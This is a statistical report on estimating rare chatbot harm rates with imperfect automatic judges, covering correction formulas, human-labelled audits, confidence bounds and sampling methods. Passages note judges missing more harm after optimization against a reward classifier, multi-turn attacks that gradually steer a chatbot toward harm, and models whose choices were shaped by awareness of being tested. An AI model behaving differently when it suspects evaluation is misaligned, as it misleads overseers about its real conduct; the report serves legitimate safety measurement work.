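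The paper says "Larger is not safer" and calls the relationship inverse. But the correlation between the logarithm of size and the share flagged was slightly positive, at 0.21. With only 14 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, which is consistent with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The models also come from different companies with different policies and training data. Comparing small and large versions from one family would be a fairer test of size.

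The labels are also weak. About 85% of the texts, including all the safe ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, and their labels are Perspective scores with a cutoff of 0.5. For those texts, the benchmark mostly measures agreement with Perspective, and the 2021 study examined Perspective's errors on detoxified text. The benchmark also tests prompts, so it doesn't directly measure how well a guard judges a chatbot's answers.

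Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on counting its "controversial" label as unsafe. If that label counts as safe, Qwen3Guard flags 47% of the unsafe texts instead of 84% and drops from first to tenth. Even with the label counted as unsafe, the model flagged 46% of the safe texts.

Part of the result holds on better labels. On the 11,553 texts with human labels, Qwen3Guard flagged 95% and gpt-oss-safeguard, the largest model, flagged only 36%. All of those texts were unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%, but the low score still shows that the largest model missed most of them. On *JailbreakBench*'s responses, by contrast, the largest open model tested, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, was one of the two most accurate judges, so size alone doesn't show how accurate a judge is.

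### Evidence to require before calling a judge gold

The most important evidence is human labels on the outputs that the judge will score. For an experiment on optimization, this means labeling random samples of responses from both the starting chatbot and the optimized one, including responses that both the proxy and the gold judge passed.

Developers should report the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate separately, with the number of labels used to estimate each. The false-alarm rate also has to be well below the harm rate being measured.

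At least two people should label each response without seeing the other's verdict, using a written definition of harm that matches the judge's own. This is uncommon. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on provoking chatbots into harmful answers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Researchers also need to fix and publish the cutoff score at which an attack counts as successful. When one GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

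Tests of a judge should also include responses designed to expose particular weaknesses. The software library *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) builds such tests, including format changes and paraphrases. None of the judges its developers tried was reliable on all of them. *HarmBench*, for example, generated responses that begin with a refusal and then comply, the kind that later caused problems in the WildGuard training runs. The HarmBench classifier was right on 96% of these, and the original Llama Guard on 51%.

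Finally, the gold judge's errors should overlap as little as possible with the proxy's. *HarmBench* supplies a second classifier for use during optimization, to keep the main one independent. On the validation set, the main classifier made 41 errors and the second made 51, with 26 in common. *HarmBench* takes this as a sign that the two are distinct enough. But independent errors would have overlapped on only three or four responses, and the second classifier was trained on half of the main one's data. Some of the shared errors may be on responses that people also find hard to label. Even so, the main classifier is much more likely than average to mislabel an output that the second one mislabels.

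A judge without this evidence can still be useful as a reference judge, especially for detecting large changes in harm.

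## Correcting a judge's harm rate with a small human-labelled sample

A judge that makes mistakes can still yield an accurate harm rate if people label a small sample of the outputs it scored. The sample shows how often the judge flags harmless outputs and how often it misses harmful ones, so a researcher can adjust the judge's total for the errors it probably contains. The correction doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong. It is also much harder when harm is rare, as it usually is after a developer has trained or filtered a chatbot against a classifier.

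### The misclassification formula

Let h be the true share of harmful outputs, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share s of the harmful outputs and a share f of the harmless ones, so it reports a harm rate of

r = s × h + f × (1 − h)

Collecting the terms that contain h gives r − f = (s − f) × h, and therefore

h = (r − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. If a judge with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 10% of a chatbot's outputs, the corrected harm rate is 5/75, or 6.7%. This judge's uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when the true rate is above it.

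Zhou and colleagues collected the kind of sample the formula requires. Two people labelled 185 responses to harmful prompts, drawn at random from each of 36 combinations of chatbot and test setup. The published agreement figures imply that 15 of the 185 were harmful. The main judge flagged 14 of those 15 and six of the 170 harmless responses, so its sensitivity was about 93% and its false-alarm rate was 3.5%. With only 15 harmful responses, the 95% interval for the sensitivity is 68% to nearly 100%. A 3.5% false-alarm rate is also far too high for measuring rare harm. Zhou and colleagues kept the judges' original labels in their main results.

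### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need the two error rates. People label a random sample of the outputs, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and the researcher adds the average difference between their labels and the judge's to the judge's overall rate:

estimate = judge's rate on all outputs + average of (human label − judge label) in the sample

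The second term is the sample's harm gap, with people as the gold judge. In the example above, a typical sample of 500 outputs would contain 7 false passes and 23 false alarms. The average difference is −16/500, or −3.2 percentage points, which lowers the judge's 10% to 6.8%. If the sample is drawn at random from the same outputs, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, though a worse judge makes it less precise.

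A tuned version, known as PPI++, starts from the human labels instead:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in the sample)

If the sample happens to contain too many flagged outputs, the second term lowers the estimate. Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how well the judge's labels predict the human ones, and is about 0.5 in this example.

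Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that the tuned version is the most precise of the three with large samples, and that the misclassification formula is the least precise. Their variance formulas give the following standard errors for the example, with 500 human labels and 10,000 further outputs that only the judge has scored:

| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
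|---|---|
| Misclassification formula | 1.46 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.13 |
| Human labels alone | 1.12 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.89 |

The judge's 10,000 extra labels therefore add precision here only if the researcher uses the tuned version, which is about as precise as an estimate from 790 human labels alone.

The differences between methods can be much larger with weak judges. Chen and colleagues used human votes between pairs of chatbots and judges that were only modestly better than guessing. With each method, they used 10% of the votes to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot. The tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true rate about 90% of the time. The misclassification formula's intervals always contained the true rate, but they were almost useless because they were 76 to 96 points wide.

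### Intervals, tests and bounds

A corrected rate needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. For the misclassification formula, Lee, Zeng and colleagues use the approximate variance

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − h)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + h² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of outputs that the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs in the human-labelled sample. Running the judge on more outputs is cheap but shrinks only the first term. The other two terms shrink only with more human labels.

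They also add a few artificial successes and failures to each count, so that a small sample without errors doesn't make the judge look perfect. In simulations with 200 human labels and 1,000 judge labels, their 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals that treated the judge's labels as correct almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, coverage was 95% to 99%. But none of the seven judges tested on those votes was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one from the human labels alone. The main simulation also tested no true rates between 0 and 5%, which is most of the range that matters for residual harm.

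A developer may only want to know whether the harm rate is below some limit L. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a hypothesis test. If the true harm rate were exactly L, the judge would on average flag a share f + (s − f) × L of answers, where s is the share of harmful answers it flags and f is the share of harmless answers it flags. A chatbot passes only if the judge's observed rate, r, is below that figure by a margin that allows for sampling error in r, s and f. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers, the test kept the chance of passing an unsafe system to about 5%, as intended. It would have failed far fewer safe systems if the judge's error rates had been known exactly.

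The guarantee is weaker when harm is rare. The theorem allows an error of 5% plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled examples of each kind, harmful and harmless, and a random sample may contain only one or two harmful ones. Feng, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get a more accurate estimate from a small sample by fitting the harm rate h, the judge's sensitivity s and its false-alarm rate f together, while keeping s and f within ranges calculated from the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% in their tests. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. Both methods introduce some bias if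 the ranges are wrong. They show that a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate causes (1 − h)/h times as much bias as an equal error in the sensitivity. This ratio is 4 when 20% of outputs are harmful and 499 when 0.2% are.

### A true rate of 0.2%

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1% scores 100,000 outputs, of which 200 are harmful. It flags 160 of the harmful outputs and 998 of the harmless ones. The estimated harm rate is therefore 1.16%, almost six times the true 0.2%, and 86% of the flags are false. If 8% of the outputs were harmful, only 13% of its flags would be false. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of models that monitor other models, uses 8% as a realistic share of malicious queries.

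The misclassification formula would recover the 0.2% if the error rates were known exactly. But suppose the researcher estimates the false-alarm rate from 500 harmless texts. The judge should flag about five, but a few more or fewer would be unremarkable:

| Flags in 500 harmless texts | Estimated false-alarm rate | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.70% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.45% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.20% |
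| 6 | 1.2% | below zero |

The estimate would more than double if the judge had flagged one fewer of the human-labelled harmless texts, and it would be negative if the judge had flagged one more. The standard error is 0.56 percentage points, nearly three times the estimated rate, and scoring another million outputs with the judge would hardly reduce it. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 points would take about 63,000 human-labelled harmless texts. People could achieve the same precision without a judge by labelling a random sample of 8,000 outputs.

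Prediction-powered inference has a similar problem. With 500 human labels, the ordinary version has a standard error of 0.45 points, compared with 0.20 for the human labels alone. Tuning lowers the 0.45 to 0.19 at best, because flags that are mostly false are a poor guide to which outputs people will call harmful. This judge would also make the test by Feng, Shen and colleagues worse than using no judge. With a limit of 0.5%, it misses, by a factor of about nine, their condition for improving on human labels.

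### Error rates before and after optimization

The misclassification formula has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the labelled sample and the set under study contain different shares of harmful outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the formula still works in this case if the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same in both. A researcher could then use an existing test set with many harmful examples. But optimization can change both rates, even when the judge and its instructions stay the same.

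In an extreme case from the Jev study by Lee and colleagues, WildGuard supplied the reward, and the share of harmful responses it confidently passed rose from 3% in the first 50 steps to 55% in the second half of training. In a second run, the share rose from 1.5% to 33%. These figures use Qwen3Guard's labels, but the increases were similar with gpt-oss's labels. Even if WildGuard had flagged every harmful response it was unsure about, its sensitivity in the first run would have dropped from 97% to 45%. Using the early sensitivity in the misclassification formula would therefore have understated the later harm rate by more than half.

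The false-alarm rate can change too. A judge rarely flags a plain refusal, so its false-alarm rate usually falls when a chatbot learns to refuse more often. Suppose it falls from 1% to 0.2% while the sensitivity stays at 80%, and 0.5% of the trained chatbot's outputs are harmful. The judge then flags about 0.6% of outputs. With the old false-alarm rate of 1%, the formula gives a negative harm rate, which a researcher would probably report as zero.

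Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, call this problem transport failure. Even when the prompts are identical, a new chatbot can write in a way that changes how the judge's scores relate to the truth. They fitted a correction on one chatbot's answers to 4,961 prompts, then tested whether the corrected scores for four other chatbots matched, on average, the "true" scores, which GPT-5 supplied. The correction held for three of them, but overstated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful chatbot by 0.31 on average. The experiment shows that a correction can fail on a new chatbot, but not how far any of the scores were from human judgments.

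Such a check is good at finding large shifts but poor at finding the small ones that matter for rare harm. With the judge from the 0.2% example, the average difference in a sample of 500 outputs has a standard error of 0.45 percentage points, so the check would often miss a shift of half a point. This is another reason to estimate the harm rate from new labels on the optimized chatbot's own outputs. In a best-of-N experiment, this means labelling the responses the system selected, not random ones from the pool.

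### A stratified audit with two judges

Most labels in a random sample go to outputs that are obviously harmless. A researcher can use the labels better by first sorting the outputs into four groups, or strata: those flagged by both judges, by only the proxy, by only the reference judge, or by neither. People then label a random sample from each stratum, and the researcher weights the results by stratum size, as in the DeepMind toxicity study.

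*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) gives real stratum sizes for 400 responses from a chatbot after safety training. Llama Guard and a DeepSeek-based judge both flagged 36, only Llama Guard flagged 26, only the DeepSeek-based judge flagged 13, and neither flagged 325. The paper takes Llama Guard's labels as the reference and reports that the DeepSeek-based judge missed 42% of the unsafe responses. That figure counts all 26 responses that only Llama Guard flagged as misses, but people might have called many of them harmless.

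For a worked example with rarer harm, take 20,000 outputs from an optimized chatbot and a budget of 600 human labels:

| Proxy | Reference judge | Outputs | Labelled | Found harmful | Outputs per label | Estimated harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 40 | 40 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Flags | Passes | 60 | 60 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Passes | Flags | 300 | 100 | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Passes | Passes | 19,600 | 400 | 1 | 49 | 49 |
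| Total | | 20,000 | 600 | 63 | | 151 |

The estimated harm rate is 151 in 20,000, or 0.76%. The proxy's rate is 0.5% and the reference judge's is 1.7%. The unweighted share of harmful labels is 10.5%, but this doesn't measure the chatbot's harm rate because it depends on how the researcher divided up the labels. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own audit of 240 responses, which deliberately oversampled cases where automatic judges disagreed. Those responses were also hard for people to classify, and 108 of the 240 were still labelled ambiguous or partial after the two raters had settled their disagreements. The rule for counting such cases could easily change the harm rate by more than the sampling error does.

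### The stratum that both judges pass

To find the standard error, let W be a stratum's share of all outputs, p the harmful share of its sample, n the number of labels and N the number of outputs in the stratum. Then

variance = Σ W² × p(1 − p)/n × (1 − n/N)

The last factor is zero for the two strata in which people labelled every output. The outputs that only the reference judge flagged contribute a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, and those that both judges passed contribute 0.24. The combined standard error is 0.25 points, and 96% of the variance comes from the outputs that both judges passed. A random sample would need about 1,200 labels to be this precise, so sorting the outputs into strata roughly halved the labelling.

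The single harmful output among those 400 labels still counts as 49 harmful outputs in the estimate, more than all those that both judges caught. The estimated rate would be 0.51% without it and 1.0% with a second one. An exact 95% interval for one harmful output in 400 runs from 0.006% to 1.4%, which corresponds to between 1 and 271 harmful outputs in the stratum. Even if the harm rates in the other three strata were known exactly, the overall rate could be from 0.5% to 1.9%.

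The judges' estimated quality depends on the same label. The reference judge flagged an estimated 90 of the 151 harmful outputs, a sensitivity of 60%. If the 400 labels had included no harmful output, its sensitivity would have appeared to be 88%. The variance formula would also have given that stratum a standard error of zero, which is clearly wrong. A count of zero therefore needs an upper bound instead.

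Moving labels between strata would lower the standard error only from 0.25 to about 0.23 points, even with the most efficient division. That division allocates labels in proportion to W × √(p(1 − p)), which puts about 515 of the 600 in the stratum that both judges passed. Halving that stratum's contribution to the standard error would take about four times its current number of labels, or roughly 1,600. Splitting the stratum further can help if the researcher can predict where the harm is, for example by separating plain refusals from other answers or using the judges' scores instead of their verdicts.

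Human mistakes matter most in this stratum as well. If one annotator wrongly calls one of the 400 outputs harmful, the estimate rises by 0.25 percentage points. A second person who checked only the outputs the first called harmful would correct some of these mistakes but would not find any harm the first person missed. The corrected rate would then tend to be too low, so it is better for both people to label all 400.

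## How many samples are needed when no harm is observed

Suppose people label 400 of the 19,600 outputs that both judges passed in the last example and find no harm. The estimated number of harmful outputs in the group is then zero, but as many as 145 could still be harmful. This limit comes from asking how high the harm rate would have to be before finding no harm in the sample became surprising.

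### The chance of finding nothing

If a share p of a chatbot's outputs is harmful, a randomly chosen output is harmless with probability 1 − p. The probability that n independent outputs are all harmless is therefore

P(no harm observed) = (1 − p)^n

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this formula to widely used sets of test prompts. At a true harm rate of 0.1%, a test with StrongREJECT's 313 prompts finds nothing 73.1% of the time, and one with AdvBench's 520 prompts finds nothing 59.4% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 5% and solving for n gives

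n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

which is about 3,000 prompts for a rate of 0.1%. For a rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, so the existing sets are large enough to detect common kinds of harm.

Kaur calls the 73.1% a false-certification probability, meaning the share of tests that a chatbot with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass. The figure is easy to misread as the chance that a chatbot with a clean result is unsafe, which also depends on how likely the chatbot was to be unsafe before the test.

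### The rule of three and the exact bound

The same equation gives an upper bound on the harm rate after a clean result. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. The exact bound is 0.57%, or one in 174, with no harm in 520 outputs, and 0.14%, or one in 701, with none in 2,100. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were at or above the bound, a sample with no harm would occur at most 5% of the time.

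The exact bound is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval from 1934, which works for any number of harmful outputs. If a sample of n contains x of them, the upper bound is the rate p at which x or fewer would turn up only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to x

For large samples, this gives an upper bound of about 4.7/n for one harmful output and 6.3/n for two. One harmful output in a sample of 3,000 therefore raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%.

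Some researchers use a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end. When no harm is observed in n outputs, this raises the upper limit from about 3/n to about 3.7/n, or from 0.57% to 0.71% for 520 outputs. Researchers should therefore state whether a published bound is one-sided or two-sided.

A test with just enough samples to catch an unsafe chatbot will also fail many safe ones. If passing requires no harmful outputs in a sample of 3,000, a chatbot with a harm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, fails 78% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, its rate would have to be about 0.007%. A developer who expects some harm to remain should plan for a larger sample and a pass rule that allows a few harmful outputs.

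### How far a clean result should change one's mind

To measure how strongly a clean result favours one harm rate over another, which an upper bound doesn't show, Kaur divides the probability of a clean result at the higher rate by its probability at the lower rate. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would then give the higher one a 44% chance instead of 50%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the chance drops from 50% to 7%.

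Kaur also argues that when harm is fairly common, for example at a rate of 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. As Kaur acknowledges, a single failure in 520 prompts is also evidence for a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because one would expect about five failures at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%.

### When the judge misses harm

All these figures assume that the gold judge recognizes every harmful output. If it flags only a share s of them and raises no false alarms, the chance that an output gets a flag is s × p. Replacing p with s × p in the earlier formulas gives a required sample of about

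n ≈ 3 / (s × p)

For a harm rate of 0.1%, a judge that catches half the harm needs about 6,000 outputs, and one that catches a tenth needs about 30,000. The upper bounds grow by the same factors:

| Outputs, none flagged | Bound if the judge catches all harm | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 313 | 0.95% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.29% | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 1.0% |
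| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.10% |

Low sensitivity occurs in practice. HarmBench's classifier caught 27 of the 48 harmful responses in the data from Wan and colleagues, and a judge may well catch a smaller share of the harm that remains after a proxy has removed the obvious cases.

The sensitivity is itself an estimate. The judge caught 27 of 48 harmful responses, so its true sensitivity could be as low as about 41%. To allow for uncertainty in both the flag rate and the sensitivity, one can divide a 97.5% upper bound on the first by a 97.5% lower bound on the second. If none of 2,100 outputs is flagged, this gives an upper bound of about 0.43% on the harm rate, three times the bound for a perfect judge.

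An automatic judge alone will rarely satisfy the assumption of no false alarms. People can read the flagged outputs and reject the false alarms, which makes a count of zero possible again. But they don't see the harmful outputs that the judge missed, so the sample still has to be larger to make up for the judge's limited sensitivity.

### Telling 0.1% from 0.2%

Showing that one chatbot is safer than another takes many more outputs than putting a limit on the harm rate of one. To detect a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each chatbot needs about

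n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500 outputs per chatbot, nearly eight times the 3,000 needed for the upper bound. On average, the two samples would contain about 24 and 47 harmful outputs. Detecting a halving or doubling of a low rate always takes roughly these numbers of harmful outputs, so distinguishing 0.01% from 0.02% would take about 235,000 outputs per chatbot.

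Even at higher rates, common prompt sets are too small for this. Kaur simulated a comparison between rates of 1% and 0.5% and found that AdvBench's 520 prompts gave a power of 22.6%. Even 2,100 prompts, the largest number in the comparison, gave only 59.3%. Distinguishing the two rates takes about 4,670 prompts per chatbot. The 2,100 prompts are also multiple-choice questions from SafetyBench, so they don't directly measure harmful writing.

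Giving both chatbots the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. If every prompt that drew a harmful response from the safer chatbot also drew one from the other, about 7,900 prompts would be enough to tell a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. If there is no such overlap, using the same prompts doesn't reduce the number needed.

If the judge catches only half the harm from both chatbots, the required sample doubles from 23,500 to about 47,000. Unequal sensitivity is a worse problem, because a larger sample can't correct it. If two chatbots both produce harm 0.2% of the time, but the judge catches 80% of it from one and 40% from the other, the second will appear to produce harm half as often. This could easily happen if one chatbot was trained against a similar judge.

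### Ten responses to one prompt

A developer could collect 3,000 outputs from 300 prompts by having the chatbot respond to each prompt ten times. But responses to the same prompt tend to be alike, so the nine extra responses add less information than responses to nine new prompts would.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four chatbots of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each chatbot answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (higher temperatures make the wording more random). A language model labelled the answers as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the chatbot, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts. Llama 3.1 refused 79.3% of the time. About 73% of prompts received the same label all 20 times from it, whereas only about 1% would have received 20 refusals if its answers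 had been independent.

Some of the changes came from the judge. For 154 prompts, Qwen2.5 gave exactly the same answer with all five seeds at the lowest temperature, yet for nine of them the judge gave those answers mixed labels.

Survey statisticians adjust for this similarity with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between their labels. The effective sample size is the total number of responses divided by the design effect. If ρ is 0, every response counts as an independent one, and if ρ is 1, repeated responses to a prompt add no information. Larsen's averages imply that ρ was at least about 0.6 for Llama 3.1's refusals. With ρ at 0.6 and ten responses per prompt, the design effect is 6.4, so 3,000 responses are worth about 470 independent ones.

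When harm is rare, the design effect is only an approximation. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt's harm rate is drawn from a beta distribution. With an average rate of 0.1% and ρ = 0.6, the model gives a 48% chance of seeing no harm in ten responses to each of 300 prompts. With one response to each of 3,000 prompts, the chance is 5%. The ρ for rare harm could differ a lot from the ρ for refusals, so researchers should estimate it from their own data when they can. If they observe no harm, the data contain no information about ρ and they have to assume a value.

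A simpler method is to count prompts instead of responses. If none of 300 prompts draws a harmful response in ten attempts, at most 1% of such prompts would do so, with 95% confidence. The harm rate for single responses can't be higher than that, so the bound holds however correlated the responses to each prompt are, though it may be higher than necessary.

Prompts can also resemble one another, because test designers often write many variations on a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones.

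Anyone who publishes a rate should therefore state what was counted. Kaur cites the 2023 model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. But Claude 2 had answered each prompt five times. So 1.2% of prompts drew at least one harmful response, while the share of responses that were harmful could have been anywhere from 0.24% (one for each of the four prompts) to 1.2% (all five for each).

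The same issue arises when people trying to provoke a chatbot adjust each request to its last reply. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, however many requests it contains. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testing firm 10a Labs sent Claude Fable 5.1 over 6,700 cybersecurity prompts before its release in September 2026 and got no output that could be used as a weapon. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.045%, but only if the prompts were independent and representative of what attackers would try.

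### A harmless rate of 100%

Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 with 300 election-related prompts that violate its usage policy, such as requests for help with deceiving voters. On the claude.ai website, it reported that 100% of responses were harmless. If each prompt received one response, the harm rate for such prompts could still be as high as 1.0% if the grader missed nothing, or 2.0% if it caught only half of the harm.

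Without the website's system prompt (standing instructions that include safety rules), the harmless rate was 99.67% ± 0.66%, which corresponds to one harmful response in 300. The stated margin puts the harm rate between −0.33% and 0.99%, which includes impossible negative values because the usual formula fails with so few harmful responses. The exact two-sided interval is 0.01% to 1.84%. The table gives no margin for its 100% figures.

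The child-safety results also include several rates of 100% for earlier Claude models, but the tables don't give the number of prompts, so a reader can't calculate a bound. A developer could fix this by publishing the numbers of harmful responses and prompts.

### Only the prompts sampled

Even an exact bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. Anthropic also ran longer conversations in which another model played a user who gradually steered toward a harmful goal. Fable 5.1 did much worse in many of these:

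| Topic and setting | Harmless, single prompts | Appropriate throughout, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Elections, claude.ai | 100% | 88% |
| Elections, no system prompt | 99.67% | 90% |
| Child safety, claude.ai | 99.98% | 100% |
| Child safety, no system prompt | 99.90% | 84% |
| Suicide and self-harm, claude.ai | 100% | 94% |
| Suicide and self-harm, no system prompt | 99.30% | 60% |

The two columns use different grading rules, and an inappropriate reply isn't necessarily dangerous. Anthropic also ran these tests without some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Still, a 1% bound from single election prompts doesn't apply to conversations, where the failure rate listed on the same website was 12%.

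Kaur makes the general argument by comparing two distributions of prompts, one for the test and one for actual use. Harm might occur only on a kind of prompt that almost never appears in the test but makes up most of actual use. The test could then show no harm at any sample size while most users received harmful answers. Ruling this out requires evidence that the two distributions are alike.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real requests to chatbots, and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. This is expected because most of the real requests were ordinary. Harmful prompts should also produce more harm than ordinary ones, so a bound from AdvBench may well be too high for everyday use. For misuse, it matters more how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of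 attacks to check them against.

A chatbot may also behave differently if it recognizes a test, and a larger sample of test prompts wouldn't remove this effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses how Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during a separate set of behavioural tests. In 35% of transcripts from Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, a judge found that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, the figure was 43%. cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

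### Guaranteed lower bounds for a single prompt

The Clopper-Pearson method has another weakness when harm is rare. Its lower bound is zero until the first harmful output appears, so until then it can't show that a chatbot can produce harm. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a positive lower bound for a single prompt without waiting for a harmful output to appear by chance.

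A language model's possible responses form a tree that branches at every token. The model assigns each branch a probability, and multiplying these along a path gives the exact probability of that text. An algorithm explores part of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful paths it finds. This total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, because unexplored paths can only add to it. Unlike a confidence interval, the bound has no sampling error.

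The tree is far too large to search in full, so the algorithm prioritizes paths that are both probable and likely to turn harmful. Nazeri and colleagues identify paths likely to turn harmful by taking 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt and computing the difference between the model's average internal activations for the two sets. The algorithm gives priority to paths whose activations point in the harmful direction. If this direction predicts harm poorly, the bound will be low but still valid.

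In one experiment, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) received a prompt asking for the ingredients of a bomb. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling produced no harmful responses, and the Clopper-Pearson intervals for the probability of harm ran from zero to about 4% or 5%. The search produced lower bounds on that probability of up to 6 in 10 million. For Microsoft's Phi-4, which received a differently worded prompt, the highest lower bound was about 3 in 100 trillion.

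The 1,000-token budget put ordinary sampling at a disadvantage. The published upper limits imply that it allowed only 69 to 95 complete answers from Llama and 11 to 13 from Phi-4. Many more samples would have taken little compute and lowered the upper limits considerably. But at a rate of 6 harmful answers in 10 million, ordinary sampling would need over a million answers for an even chance of seeing one, so the search does find something that ordinary sampling would probably miss.

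The method doesn't improve the upper bound, which a developer needs to show that harm is rare. It also requires access to the model's token probabilities and internal activations, and so far it covers only one prompt at a time. The guarantee also depends on how harm is defined. In the experiments with Llama and Phi-4 described above, a response counted as harmful once it contained one of three chemical names, even if it gave only general information. The method also assumes that a harmful response can't become harmless again as it continues. That is true with a list of forbidden words, but a guard model might flag the first half of an answer and pass the full answer.

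## Estimating harms too rare for plain sampling

If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a prompt only once in 100,000 tries, estimating that rate by plain sampling takes a very large number of answers. Even a 95% upper bound of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 answers with no harmful ones among them. The tree search by Nazeri and colleagues gives only a lower bound. Researchers have tried two ways of estimating such rates with fewer samples. One is to sample from a version of the chatbot made more harmful and correct for the difference. The other is to measure the probability of harm for each prompt in a small test, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities to a much larger set of prompts.

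### Drawing from a steered model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling, a long-established technique for rare events. They steer a chatbot toward harm, draw k answers from the steered version and weight each answer x:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ w(x) × j(x), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the real chatbot writes x, q(x) is the probability that the steered one does, and j(x) is 1 if the judge flags x and 0 otherwise.

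The estimate is unbiased because the steered model's probabilities cancel. The steered model writes x with probability q(x), and x then contributes p(x)/q(x) × j(x). The average contribution is therefore

Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × j(x) = Σ p(x) × j(x)

which is the rate at which the judge would flag the real chatbot's answers. This works only if the steered model can write every flagged answer that the real one can.

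To build the steered version, Angell and colleagues found a direction in the chatbot's internal activations that is associated with refusing. Their method was much like that of Nazeri and colleagues, but used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Removing part of the activations along this direction makes the chatbot refuse less often.

### When the weights explode

Suppose the real chatbot gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 tries. Most of its harmful answers are hedged with warnings, and a few are blunt. The table shows two possible steered versions:

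| Answer | Real chatbot | Steered evenly | Weight | Steered unevenly | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, hedged | 0.008% | 20% | 0.0004 | 0.01% | 0.8 |
| Harmful, blunt | 0.002% | 5% | 0.0004 | 25% | 0.00008 |
| Harmless | 99.99% | 75% | 1.33 | 74.99% | 1.33 |

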